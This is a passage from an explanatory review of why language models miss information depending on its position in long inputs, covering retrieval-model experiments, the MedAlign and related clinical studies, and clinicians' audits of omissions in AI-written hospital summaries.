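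Training length may not account for the whole 27.6-point advantage. The researchers had lengthened the training texts with office announcements, and the main test used the same kind of filler. The advantage shrank to 13.2 points when the filler was encyclopedia sentences, and disappeared when it was text from Laya's other tasks. Part of what the second copy learned was probably to ignore office announcements.

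Scores for real hospital summaries also fall as the records get longer. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, similarity to the doctor's summary dropped from 45.5 for short records to 29.1 for long ones. The cause is harder to identify here because the long records also described more complicated stays, which are harder to summarize at any length.

The attention pattern in Longformer and LED is another possible source of bias. To save computation, most tokens attend only to their neighbors, while a few global tokens exchange information with the whole input. In the Japanese hospital model, each token could attend to 128 tokens on either side, so information could travel 1,024 tokens through the eight layers, which was the length of the input. The man's nodule is mentioned 48,000 tokens from the start of his record. Covering that distance would take 375 such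 layers, so within the encoder, information from that far away has to pass through the global tokens.

Designers often make the first token global. This gives no clear reason to expect a model to favor the start of the input, because a global token can attend to the nodule as directly as to the allergy. Which information the token picks up depends on the model's training.

### What the training texts reward

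In news stories, a sentence's position alone predicts much of what a human summary will include. A model that learns from news summaries can therefore do well by relying on the opening, whatever its design. In an extreme case from question answering, *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) trained three models only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. All three, including BERT, which has no causal mask, then did much worse on ordinary questions.

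Medical training data could also cause omissions. Doctors' discharge summaries often lack test results, so a model trained on them may leave out findings like the nodule wherever they appear in the record.

Training on news could teach a model to favor the beginning of an input but not the end, so it does not explain the U-shape. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U-shape arises because some training text requires information from anywhere in the input, while some requires mainly the most recent words.

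They tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model repeats the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it repeats the last one to seven items, with the number chosen at random for each trial. The final item is therefore always part of the answer, while the seventh from the end is included in only one trial in seven.

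After training on free recall alone, the models repeated the lists almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first items. After training on running span alone, they favored the end of the list. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, its accuracy on the full list became U-shaped. The same thing happened in a task closer to ordinary language modeling, in which the models saw part of a sequence again and had to continue it.

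The preference for the start is more surprising because free recall rewards all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to one-way reading. A recurrent network, which also reads in order, favored the start in free recall, while the encoder-decoder model T5 recalled every position about equally well. Attention sinks also contributed. Disrupting the layers with a strong sink on the first token worsened free recall, most of all for the first item, but had no significant effect on running span. The disruption also removed the U-shape from GPT-2.

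The experiment shows that a mixture of demands can produce a U-shape, but it does not establish the researchers' suggestion that the U-shape is the best response to that mixture. The Llama model learned the same two recall tasks and remained almost perfect at every position, although it now began its answers from both ends of the list. A small model may favor the ends because it cannot perform well at every position. The researchers also did not measure how often each demand occurs in ordinary training text.

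T5's flat curve is weaker evidence for encoder-decoder models than it looks, because T5 was trained only on free recall. If its training had also rewarded recall of the last items, T5 might have favored them too. Such a reward would not necessarily improve recall of a late fact. The nodule's depth of 0.8 corresponds to item 51 in a list of 64, well before the last seven.

### Search models and late passages

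Models used for search provide stronger evidence about training data, because researchers have changed the data while keeping the design the same. In this kind of search, an encoder turns each passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the question. The system returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, tested how well search methods find web passages of 500 to 1,024 words when the answer is in the first, middle or last third. They scored the results out of 100, with higher scores when the right passage ranked nearer the top.

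| Method | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| Embeddings: bge-m3 | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Embeddings: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Embeddings: NV-Embed-v2 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| Reranker: bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Most embedding models did worse when the answer came later in the passage, while keyword search and rerankers barely changed. An embedding model encodes the whole passage before anyone asks a question, so the embedding can leave out the detail that answers it. Rerankers avoid this problem because they read the question and the passage together.

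*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten embedding models on documents of up to 2,048 tokens in ten languages, grouping the documents by length to separate the effect of position from that of length. Most models were biased toward the start of the document, and this bias grew with document length, though NV-Embed-v2 was biased toward the end.

A preference for the start also appears in encoders without a causal mask. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles in different orders and compared each article's own embedding with the embedding of the whole document. Whichever article came first was represented best. The second and third were usually represented worst, so representation did not worsen steadily toward the end.

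In one of the models, gte-multilingual-base, the token that supplies the embedding gave the most attention to the opening text. In *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) changed the upper half of the model's layers so that this token's attention was spread evenly over the text. The search score rose from 72.2 to 77.7 for answers in the last third of the text and fell from 87.2 to 82.7 for answers in the first third. Uneven attention therefore caused part of the bias, but this result doesn't explain why the model learned to attend unevenly.

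In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) tracked a T5-based encoder-decoder search model through its training to find where its bias toward early text came from. After the model had learned to fill in missing words, it was about equally accurate in every tenth of the input. The bias appeared in the next stage, when the model learned to match random excerpts from the same web page. The excerpts could come from anywhere on the page, so the researchers suspect the bias arose because openings represent the rest of a page better than later parts do. The bias grew in the last stage, when the model learned from real search questions. Half of the relevant passages in that stage's training data began within the first 746 characters of the page.

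Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They trained four encoders and four decoder-only models on questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, or on an even mixture, keeping the number of examples and the mix of article lengths the same. All eight models came to favor the part their training questions covered. When the answer was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on ends. When the answer came after character 500, it scored 0.41 and 0.70, respectively.

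Longformer, one of the eight models, also favored the end after training on examples with the relevant information there, so its local attention does not force it to favor the start. On short passages, training on the even mixture cut the gap between the best and worst positions by 57 to 87 percent compared with each model's most uneven training. Training data was therefore the largest cause of the bias in this experiment, but some bias remained. The models also had slight preferences before this training, with encoders favoring the start and decoder-only models the end.

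Standard tests can hide the problem or even give higher scores to models that have it. On FEVER, a collection in which most of the evidence comes early, Yu and colleagues' models averaged 0.49 after training on beginnings and 0.36 after training on the even mixture. A developer who chose a search model by that score would pick the biased model.

This matters for medical summaries because some systems search the record first and give the summarizer only the passages they find. If the search misses the radiologist's report, the summarizer never receives the nodule finding, just as in truncation. In such a system, the nodule's position within the passage matters, rather than its position in the record. A report on a scan for a blood clot may discuss the clot first and mention the nodule near the end. If the system makes one embedding for the whole report, a search for findings that need follow-up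 could rank the report too low. A reranker could correct the ranking, but only if the first search returned the report. The tests used web pages and Wikipedia articles, so they do not show how often this happens with hospital records.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response to a change in the input or the training.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result if the suspicion is right |
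|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Move the nodule across the input limit in small steps | The model can answer questions about it on one side of the limit and can only guess on the other |
| Training length | Train on longer texts with the important facts spread evenly, and leave the limit alone | The nodule returns in long records, while short ones change little |
| Training data | Keep the training texts the same length, but put the important facts late | The model's preference moves toward the end |
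| Causal mask | Give a one-way and a two-way model the same training | Only the one-way model favors the start |
| Search before summarizing | Give the summarizer the radiologist's report directly | The nodule returns |

A hospital that buys a finished product can't retrain the model, but it can check the text the model received to see whether truncation or search left out the nodule. It can also shorten the record while keeping the nodule at depth 0.8. If the model still omits the nodule when the record is only a few hundred tokens long, training length is an unlikely cause. By that test, neither truncation nor training length explains the "lost in the later" pattern that Tao and colleagues found in short lists of facts.

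## Tests of position effects on medical records

Hospital records are long, repetitive and full of nearly identical passages. Language models had trouble with all three features in other tests, but few researchers have tested how the position of information affects models' performance on medical text. The study with the most striking result has serious flaws.

In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) tested whether six older models' accuracy on clinicians' questions varied with where the answer was in the patient's record. Accuracy was 59.5 percent when the answer was at a depth of 0.2 to 0.3, and 37.6 percent when it was at 0.7 to 0.8. Basu presents this as the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but the band with the lowest accuracy is in the last third of the record. The man's nodule, at 0.8, is on the edge of that band.

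### The questions and the records

The questions come from *MedAlign*, for which Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians to write instructions for an imagined AI assistant, such as a request to summarize a patient's last annual physical. The researchers matched the instructions to 276 real patient records, and clinicians wrote reference answers for 303 of the instructions. Nine clinicians then judged the responses of six model versions, three of which were GPT-4 with different settings.

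Basu searched each record for the reference answer, found it for 270 questions, and noted how far into the record it appeared. The analysis has 366 entries per model, probably because three clinicians had reviewed about 50 of the questions and each review was counted separately. Basu sorted the 2,196 entries from all the models into ten bands by the answer's depth in the record.

### What the models could see

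The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, and most of the models received only a small part of them. When a record was too long, Fleming and colleagues kept only the most recent text. Four of the six model versions had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which was too small for any of the records. Only 19.6 percent of the records fit within the standard GPT-4's limit of 32,768 tokens. Another version of GPT-4 processed the whole record in chunks of about 30,000 tokens, oldest first, and revised its answer after each chunk.

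The table shows which facts about the man each version would have received from a 60,000-token record, and how many of its MedAlign answers the clinicians judged correct.

| Model version | Allergy (0.05) | Heart failure (0.5) | Nodule (0.8) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole record in chunks | seen | seen | seen | 65.0% |
| GPT-4, 32,768 tokens | cut | seen | seen | 60.1% |
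| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | cut | cut | cut | 51.8% |
| Vicuna-13B, 2,048 tokens | cut | cut | cut | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, 2,048 tokens | cut | cut | cut | 33.3% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct, 2,048 tokens | cut | cut | cut | 31.7% |

Basu appears to have used the answers released with MedAlign, so the same cuts apply. In a record of average length, only one of the six versions would have received a fact at a depth of 0.2 to 0.3, where accuracy was highest, and two would have received a fact at 0.7 to 0.8, where it was lowest. The models therefore did best on questions whose answers, according to Basu's labels, most of them did not receive.

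One explanation is that facts are copied between notes, so Basu's search may have found a fact in an early note while the model read a later copy. Some questions are also easy to answer without the record, because a model that guesses that a patient does not take steroids will often be right. In both cases, the depth Basu recorded is not where the model got its answer.

The MedAlign results are better evidence about truncation. GPT-4's share of correct answers fell 8.3 points when Fleming and colleagues reduced its context limit from 32,768 tokens to 2,048, and rose 4.9 points when they gave it the whole record in chunks. However, the clinicians ranked the chunked version's answers slightly lower on average than the standard version's, even though more of them were correct.

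### Whether the gap could be chance

The figures for the best and worst bands are also imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals (the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 46.3 to 71.0 percent and 23.2 to 52.5 percent respectively. The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real. A bigger problem is that Basu chose these two bands after seeing the results for all ten, and the highest of ten uncertain figures is usually too high and the lowest too low.

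The intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points for each band. If all ten bands were that uncertain and depth made no difference, the best and worst bands would still differ by about 21 points on average, close to Basu's gap of 21.9 points.

Basu gives a separate interval for the gap between the best and worst bands, from 17.7 to 45.2 points, which excludes zero. But if Basu picked the best and worst bands again each time the data was resampled, the gap could not have been zero or less, because the best band can never score lower than the worst. The measured gap is near the bottom of the interval, which suggests that Basu used this method.

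The effect is much smaller in a comparison that doesn't rely on extremes. Average accuracy was 43.2 percent for answers at depths between 0.3 and 0.7 and 45.2 percent for the rest, a difference of 2.0 points. Basu reports both this difference and the larger one between extremes, and argues that the latter matters more in medicine because it is the worst case. This argument depends on another set of questions being likely to have the same worst band, which the study doesn't show.

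Basu also notes that all six model versions had similar curves. This adds little evidence of a position effect, because they all answered the same questions and five of them came from two model families. If the questions in one band happened to be hard, every model would do badly there. Finding the latest blood sugar result is much easier than giving a full account of a patient's heart treatment, and Basu did not move any facts to separate the effect of difficulty from that of depth. The deepest dip was in cardiology, which had only 24 entries per model.

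### Disagreement about where the answers are

Another group located the answers to MedAlign's questions in a different way. Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, took dates from the clinicians' written explanations of their answers and converted them to positions:

Position = (date of the evidence − first date in the record) ÷ (last date − first date)

By this measure, 55.3 percent of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, and 29.5 percent concerned the last twentieth. This may be why GPT-4 could answer half of the questions from fewer than 2,048 tokens of recent text. But only 34 percent of the 83 questions that Basu set aside for a second experiment had answers in the last 30 percent of the record.

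Some of the disagreement may come from the scale used to measure depth. A patient may have few notes from the first eight years of a ten-year record and hundreds from the last two. A fact from the start of the ninth year would be at a depth of 0.8 by date but close to the beginning by number of notes. Neither study reports depth in tokens.

### Giving the model less to read

In the second experiment, Basu tested whether a model answers better when it receives only selected parts of the record. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 83 questions from several kinds of input. One was the record cut off after 16,384 tokens. Another was the model's own summaries of the record, each covering about 30 events.

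Two other inputs each had the five most recent events plus 20 sentences from the record. A keyword search chose the sentences for one input, and a small trained network chose them for the other. The network scored each sentence in the record for relevance to the question. In its training data, a sentence counted as relevant if it shared at least one word of four or more letters with the clinician's answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that the language model Claude Haiku judged correct.

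| Input | Answer at 0.3 to 0.7 (30 questions) | Answer elsewhere (53) | All (83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record cut at 16,384 tokens | 6.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Sentences from keyword search | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Summaries of chunks | 20.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| Sentences from the trained selector | 16.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |

The selector did best overall, but the scores are too low to show much about position. With the cut record, the model got three questions right, two with answers in the middle, so there was no lost-in-the-middle effect for the selector to correct. The chunk summaries did slightly better than the selector on questions with answers in the middle, with six correct against five.

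Truncation cannot explain all of the failures with the cut record. The model probably received most of the first fifth of each record, yet it answered none of the 13 questions whose answers were in the first tenth. Basu also gave the model just the sentence identified as containing the answer, plus the five most recent events, and it answered 10.8 percent of the questions correctly. Some questions needed several facts, and some of the identified sentences may have shared only a word with the real answer. But if a model fails nine times out of ten when given the supposed answer, better retrieval from a long record would not help much.

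The selector's own score is also doubtful. In a second check, Claude Haiku judged whether the same answers gave specific, direct information, without seeing the evidence. The published agreement rate implies that only 3 of the selector's 21 correct answers also passed this check. Basu attributes the disagreement to cautious phrases such as "based on the record". That may be right, but an answer that says too little to be wrong could also have passed the first check and failed the second, and no clinician read the answers.

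Basu repeated the experiment with a model twice as large, and the selector again did best, at 21.7 percent. The results suggest that small models answer better from a short, focused input, but do not show that position in the record caused the original errors.

### Openings against random sentences

*Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* (2026) is a study of how to shorten clinical text to save money on tokens. Qureshi, Martin and Peng used 100 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. One method kept the opening of each note up to a token limit. Another, which they call "shuffled", filled the same limit with sentences picked at random. GPT-4o summarized the selected text, and they scored each summary from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the doctor's account of the hospital stay.

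| Token limit | Opening of the note | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.247 | 0.230 |
| 512 | 0.264 | 0.257 |
| 1,024 | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| 2,048 | 0.280 | 0.271 |

The opening had a small advantage at 256 tokens and almost none at 512 and 1,024. The larger difference at 2,048 tokens is probably noise. The median note had 2,175 tokens, so nearly half the notes would fit completely at that limit with either method.

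Qureshi and colleagues tested whether the opening of a discharge note has more useful content than a random sample of its sentences, and it seems to have slightly more. They suggest that language models are robust to the order of their input, but the experiment can't show this because they put the chosen sentences back in their original order before GPT-4o read them. A discharge note is also a finished summary of a stay, so the result may not apply to a record built up day by day.

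Word overlap may also be too crude to detect a lost finding. GPT-4o scored 0.277 when given the whole note and 0.230 when given random sentences totaling about an eighth of it. Removing about seven-eighths of the text lowered the score by only 0.047, so omitting one nodule would hardly change it.

In a different task, GPT-4o answered 500 questions about medical research from shortened texts, and keeping only the opening gave the worst results. With a limit of 64 tokens, it scored 0.233 when given the opening and 0.412 when given random sentences. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the opening's poor result to key information appearing later in those texts.

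### Summaries of a hospital stay

In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the order of medical data before giving it to a model. "Zero-shot" means they gave the models no examples and no training for the task. They tested five open models on records of intensive care patients aged 65 or older who had stayed in the hospital for more than three days.

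To write discharge summaries, the models received clinical notes, measurements such as lab results and vital signs, or both. When the input had only measurements, the summaries were slightly better with these shuffled than in date order. The researchers think this is because patients are usually stable just before discharge, so the order of their last measurements matters little.

Despite the paper's title, Kruse and colleagues used short inputs, covering only the last 24 or 48 hours of each stay and averaging about 500 and 1,940 tokens respectively. In a two-week stay, a scan at depth 0.8 would happen on about the eleventh day, so neither window would include the nodule unless a later note repeated it. The shuffling also moved everything at once, so the test does not show what happened to any single value.

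In a second task, the models wrote the assessment and plan for each day of the stay. They received the day's data with no earlier notes, with the previous day's note, or with all earlier notes. The table covers the four models that read the input directly. It shows averages of three measures of similarity to the doctor's version, scored out of 100.

| Model | No earlier notes | Previous day's note | All earlier notes |
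|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.8 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.8 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4 | 44.2 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 37.9 | 44.9 | 44.5 |

The previous day's note helped every model, and adding the older notes made little difference. Truncation may partly explain this for Mistral, which had a window of about 4,000 tokens, and Llama, which had about 8,000. Inputs with all earlier notes averaged 6,875 tokens and reached nearly 10,000 by the fourth day. Qwen and DeepSeek had 128,000-token windows, so truncation doesn't explain their results. One possible explanation is that doctors carry important information forward, so the older notes contain little that the latest one lacks.

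An emergency physician also reviewed ten pairs of discharge summaries written by Qwen. The model had trouble with early diagnoses that doctors later ruled out, treating them as if they still applied. In the man's case, such a summary could still give pneumonia as the cause of his symptoms. This is a failure to use later information, but it may have little to do with position. The model would have made the same mistake if it had processed the correction but did not treat it as replacing the first diagnosis.

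*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* reports that the order of information affected how well older models diagnosed patients. The best order differed between diseases, so no single part of the input was always the safest place for an important fact.

### Medical facts planted in French text

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tested the effect of position by placing an invented fact, such as a morphine dose or a blood pressure reading, at the start, middle or end of French biomedical texts of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Their model was encoder-only, so it does not write summaries. It condensed each text into a single token's vector, which a small added network used to decide whether a given fact was present. False versions of a fact changed only the values, so recognizing the topic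 was not enough to tell whether the fact was present.

One study compared two ways of training an encoder on medical text. The first hid some of the words and had the model fill them in. The second began with left-to-right training under a causal mask, then returned to filling in hidden words. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy; the first method averaged 51.6 percent and the second 62.2 percent.

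The second method's advantage was largest for facts in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because left-to-right training gives the model feedback on every word, while the final stage of fill-in training gives feedback on only 15 percent of them. If they are right, a period of training with a causal mask can make a model use different positions more evenly, although the mask favors early tokens in an untrained model.

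The researchers made 1,500 pairs and kept 15 percent of them for the final test. If these were divided evenly, each combination of length and position had only about 15 pairs, so the results for individual positions are very uncertain. The first encoder's accuracy at 8,192 tokens was 43 percent, which is worse than guessing and probably due to chance. The encoder also had to compress the text before it had any information about which fact to look for, as embedding models used for search do, so the results may not apply to summarizing.

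### What models choose to ask about

Cui and colleagues also studied which parts of real records a model picks out. They had a language model read patients' timelines and write questions and answers about them, with the dates of the supporting evidence. The questions were far more often about the beginning and end of the timeline than the middle.

This fits the lost-in-the-middle pattern better than a steady loss toward the end. But first visits and recent visits may contain more information worth asking about, and the researchers did not shuffle the visits to check.

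They then trained models on three equal-sized sets of questions about the same patients. One set concentrated on recent visits, one concentrated on both ends of the timeline, and one covered the timeline evenly. The models generally did best when the test questions were distributed like the training questions, and even coverage helped particularly on tests that covered the whole timeline. This agrees with the experiments on search models, in which training data strongly affected which positions a model favored.

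### Other tests on patient records

The LongHealth test could measure position effects well. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 invented patients, whose files run from 5,090 to 6,754 words. The test asks each question five times with the patient's documents in a different order, so the same fact appears at several depths. However, the standard score is the overall percentage of correct answers, which averages over those depths. Researchers with the individual answers could compare a model's accuracy on the same question when the relevant document came early and when it came late.

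Other tests use real records without moving the facts in them. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) has 100 patient timelines that average 74,512 tokens, a little longer than the man's record. It presents each patient's hospital admissions in date order as sessions of one long conversation, and compares models by type of question. Differences in scores between question types may reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the location of the answers.

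Record length is easier to study than position, but its effects are inconsistent. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the total length of a patient's notes had almost no correlation (0.039) with the completeness of the AI summary, but summaries were slightly less complete when progress notes were longer. Summaries tended to score higher when the system had selected the available imaging reports (4.05 versus 3.58), though this difference could be due to chance. For a finding like the nodule, whether the system selects the radiologist's report may matter more than where the report is in the input.

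### The missing experiment

None of these studies placed the same finding at different depths in real patient records and checked whether the summaries included it, and there may be no published study that did. *Divide and summarize* comes closest in design. Its texts have 6, 9 or 12 paragraphs with one known fact in each, and the researchers checked which facts were missing from summaries by small models. But they tested each position only once per document, so they had to group the facts into beginning, middle and end. The texts are also far shorter than the record of a long hospital stay.

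Another limitation is that the summarizing and question-answering models in the studies by Basu, Qureshi and colleagues, and Kruse and colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra retrieves text almost perfectly from much longer inputs, so the older models' error rates are weak evidence of what it would leave out of a discharge summary. None of the studies used transcripts of doctor's visits either.

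To test position effects directly, researchers would take real records that don't mention a lung nodule and insert one radiologist's report of a nodule at several depths. They would have to keep the report's date fixed, because a nodule found on the first day of a stay may call for different follow-up than one found on the last. They would also need copies of each record with the report's date hidden, to check whether the model was responding to the date or to the position. To reliably detect a drop from 90 to 80 percent in how often summaries mention the nodule, they would need about 200 summaries at each depth, or fewer if they used the same records at every depth.

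## Clinicians' audits of what AI summaries leave out

Most of the evidence on what AI summaries omit in practice comes from audits, because experiments that move a finding to different positions in real records are lacking. In an audit, clinicians compare an AI summary with the patient's record and list its errors. Recent audits have usually found more omissions than hallucinations, but the omission rates they report range from 3.45 to 50 percent, partly because they count different things.

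### How an audit works

An auditor checks for hallucinations by looking in the record for support for each statement in the summary. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the auditor has to start from the record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) splits this search into two judgments: whether a sentence in the record is important enough to belong in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. To find the missing nodule, an auditor would have to read about 36,000 words, decide that an 8-millimeter nodule belongs in the summary, and confirm that the summary doesn't mention it in other words.

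Clinicians don't always agree on whether a summary covers something. Lin and colleagues gave two internal medicine clinicians 300 sentences from hospital notes and asked whether the doctor's summary stated each one, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The number of omissions auditors find also depends on where they look. Lin and colleagues built a program that learns from doctors' past summaries which sentences tend to be included, then lists those that look important but are missing from an AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. When a general-purpose language model ranked the candidates for the same summaries, the clinicians confirmed 3.3 per summary.

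Neither figure is a full count of omissions, because the clinicians judged only the candidates on the lists. Two sentences about the same fact could count as two omissions. Each candidate also came with a computer-written explanation that may have swayed the reviewers. If doctors often leave incidental nodules out of their own summaries, the program may rank such a nodule too low to reach the list.

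Some auditors compare the AI summary with the doctor's summary of the same stay rather than with the patient's record. This is quicker, but the doctor may have known things that the model never received. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) gave a model structured data, such as diagnoses and abnormal lab values, on 25 pancreatic surgery patients in Heidelberg. They checked ten of the doctors' summaries and found that only 54 percent of the text in the two main sections, by number of characters, was in that data.

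A clinician who reviewed summaries for *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* found that no model reliably included everything in the doctors' versions. The researchers think doctors often decide on follow-up only when they write the summary, so the earlier notes don't contain it. Comparing a model's summary with the doctor's can therefore make the model appear to omit information that was never in its input.

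### Why the rates are hard to compare

Suppose clinicians audit 100 summaries, each written from a 600-sentence record, and find 60 omissions in 40 of the summaries. They could report the same result as 40 percent of summaries having an omission, as 0.6 omissions per summary, or as omissions amounting to 0.1 percent of the source sentences.

Published rates differ in the same way. Kahl and colleagues quote one study in which 47 percent of emergency department summaries omitted relevant information, and another, the safety framework by Asgari and colleagues, which found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent across 450 notes. The 47 percent is a share of summaries, whereas the omission rate in the Asgari study is a share of the sentences in the source, and its hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the AI-written notes. Asgari and colleagues all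 list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London software company.

A rate per sentence can be converted into a rough rate per summary:

Share of summaries with at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate per sentence)^(number of sentences)

For notes of 30 sentences and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent, the formula gives 36 percent of notes with at least one hallucination. For sources of 100 sentences and an omission rate of 3.45 percent, it gives 97 percent of summaries with at least one omission. The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the true shares would be lower. Even so, an omission rate of 3.45 percent could easily leave more summaries incomplete than the 47 percent in the emergency study.

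The reported rates also depend on what counts as an error. Asgari and colleagues include omissions they class as minor in their 3.45 percent, while the emergency study counted only missing information that its reviewers thought relevant enough to include.

### Emergency notes in San Francisco

The 47 percent comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write discharge summaries from the doctors' notes for 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Two doctors training in emergency medicine independently compared each summary with its note. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior doctor's help if necessary. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one error of each kind.

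| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (contradicts the note) | 36 | 10 |
| Hallucination (not in the note) | 64 | 42 |
| Omission | 50 | 47 |
| No error of any kind | 10 | 33 |

GPT-4's summaries had far fewer inaccuracies and hallucinations than GPT-3.5's, but almost as many had omissions. This may be because GPT-4's summaries were shorter, with a median length of 235 words compared with about 370 for GPT-3.5.

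GPT-4 most often left out physical examination findings (20 percent of summaries) and details from the history of the patient's complaint (10 percent). In their comments, the reviewers mentioned a cut on the left side, a heart murmur and a concern about a Tylenol overdose. Eight comments were about missing imaging, the category the man's nodule would fall into.

The measured hallucination rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The notes had blanks where software had removed identifying details, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations that reviewers described in their comments came from GPT-4 filling in those blanks. A hospital's own notes have no such blanks, so omissions would probably outnumber hallucinations by more than in this study.

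Extreme input length cannot explain the omissions. Williams and colleagues excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more so that every note would fit in GPT-3.5's context window, and the typical note had about 800 words. Each time, the model received the whole source, which was a single document. Position could still have played a part, since Tao and colleagues found that models neglected late facts in lists of no more than 50 sentences. But many of the omissions may reflect different opinions about what belongs in the summary of an emergency visit, such as whether to mention a murmur.

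A senior emergency doctor rated the harm each of GPT-4's errors could cause, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The average score was 0.57, with omissions averaging 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other left out a patient's eye pressure measurement. The highest score was 6, for a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

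The low average is only partly reassuring. The study excluded patients admitted to the hospital, so the sickest were not in it. An average also hides rare, serious errors among many trivial ones. The omission of the man's nodule would be hard to score on this scale, because most nodules are harmless but a few are early cancers. A rater might give it a 0 or 1 based on the likely outcome, or a 7 based on the worst one.

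### Tools in hospital use

Some evaluations cover tools that hospitals had installed or were preparing to install. In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten San Diego doctors, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried Epic's chart-summary tool on recent patients' records in a test system. They rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and wrote comments on 147. Of those comments, 46 were about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other false statements. Another 27 mentioned technical limits, mainly the cap on tokens.

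These figures count complaints, so they are hard to convert into an error rate. If no summary drew more than one complaint about missing information, then 31 percent of the summaries with comments, or 22 percent of all rated summaries, drew one. The doctors also recorded only what they noticed, and Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination. The true ratio of omissions to hallucinations may therefore be higher than nine to one.

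Kahl and colleagues' categories don't match those of the emergency study either. One of the five comments about false statements concerned a narrowed heart valve, described as severe in a specialist's note but moderate in the summary. Williams and colleagues would have counted that as an inaccuracy, because the correct severity was in the source. Another doctor complained that a summary left out a premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had changed. Kahl and colleagues use that omission as their example of possible bias against women.

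Unusually, the study offers some evidence about causes. Its separate count for technical limits shows that truncation was common, as expected for a tool that had to fit both the notes and the summary into 8,192 tokens. But doctors also frequently reported that summaries omitted facts from the notes the tool had summarized, and a larger context window would not necessarily have prevented those omissions.

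In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated 706 summaries from a newer Epic tool, IP Insights. The summaries came from 445 patient encounters at seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai health system. On average, the tool used 5.8 percent of the available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). If the man's notes were all the same length, that share of his record would be about 3,500 tokens. A tool that read only the newest 5.8 percent would start at a depth of 0.94, well after the nodule.

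Because the summaries used so few notes, the choice of notes could cause many more omissions than the way the model handles the text it receives. The summaries were not necessarily incomplete, since hospital notes repeat one another and a good selection could cover most of what matters.

The preprint's main error rate is for hallucinations, which were flagged by a program rather than by clinicians. The program split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and flagged 11.79 percent of them, or about seven per summary. On 295 claims from five summaries, it agreed with physicians 96.95 percent of the time, disagreeing on nine. If it made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be between about 9 and 15 percent. Five summaries are also too few to show that the program works equally well across seven hospitals.

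When the tool generated a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. Notes that staff added in between may explain some of the differences. But if a summary can change from one attempt to the next, a finding missing from one version may appear in another, and auditors who check only one version cannot tell how often this happens.

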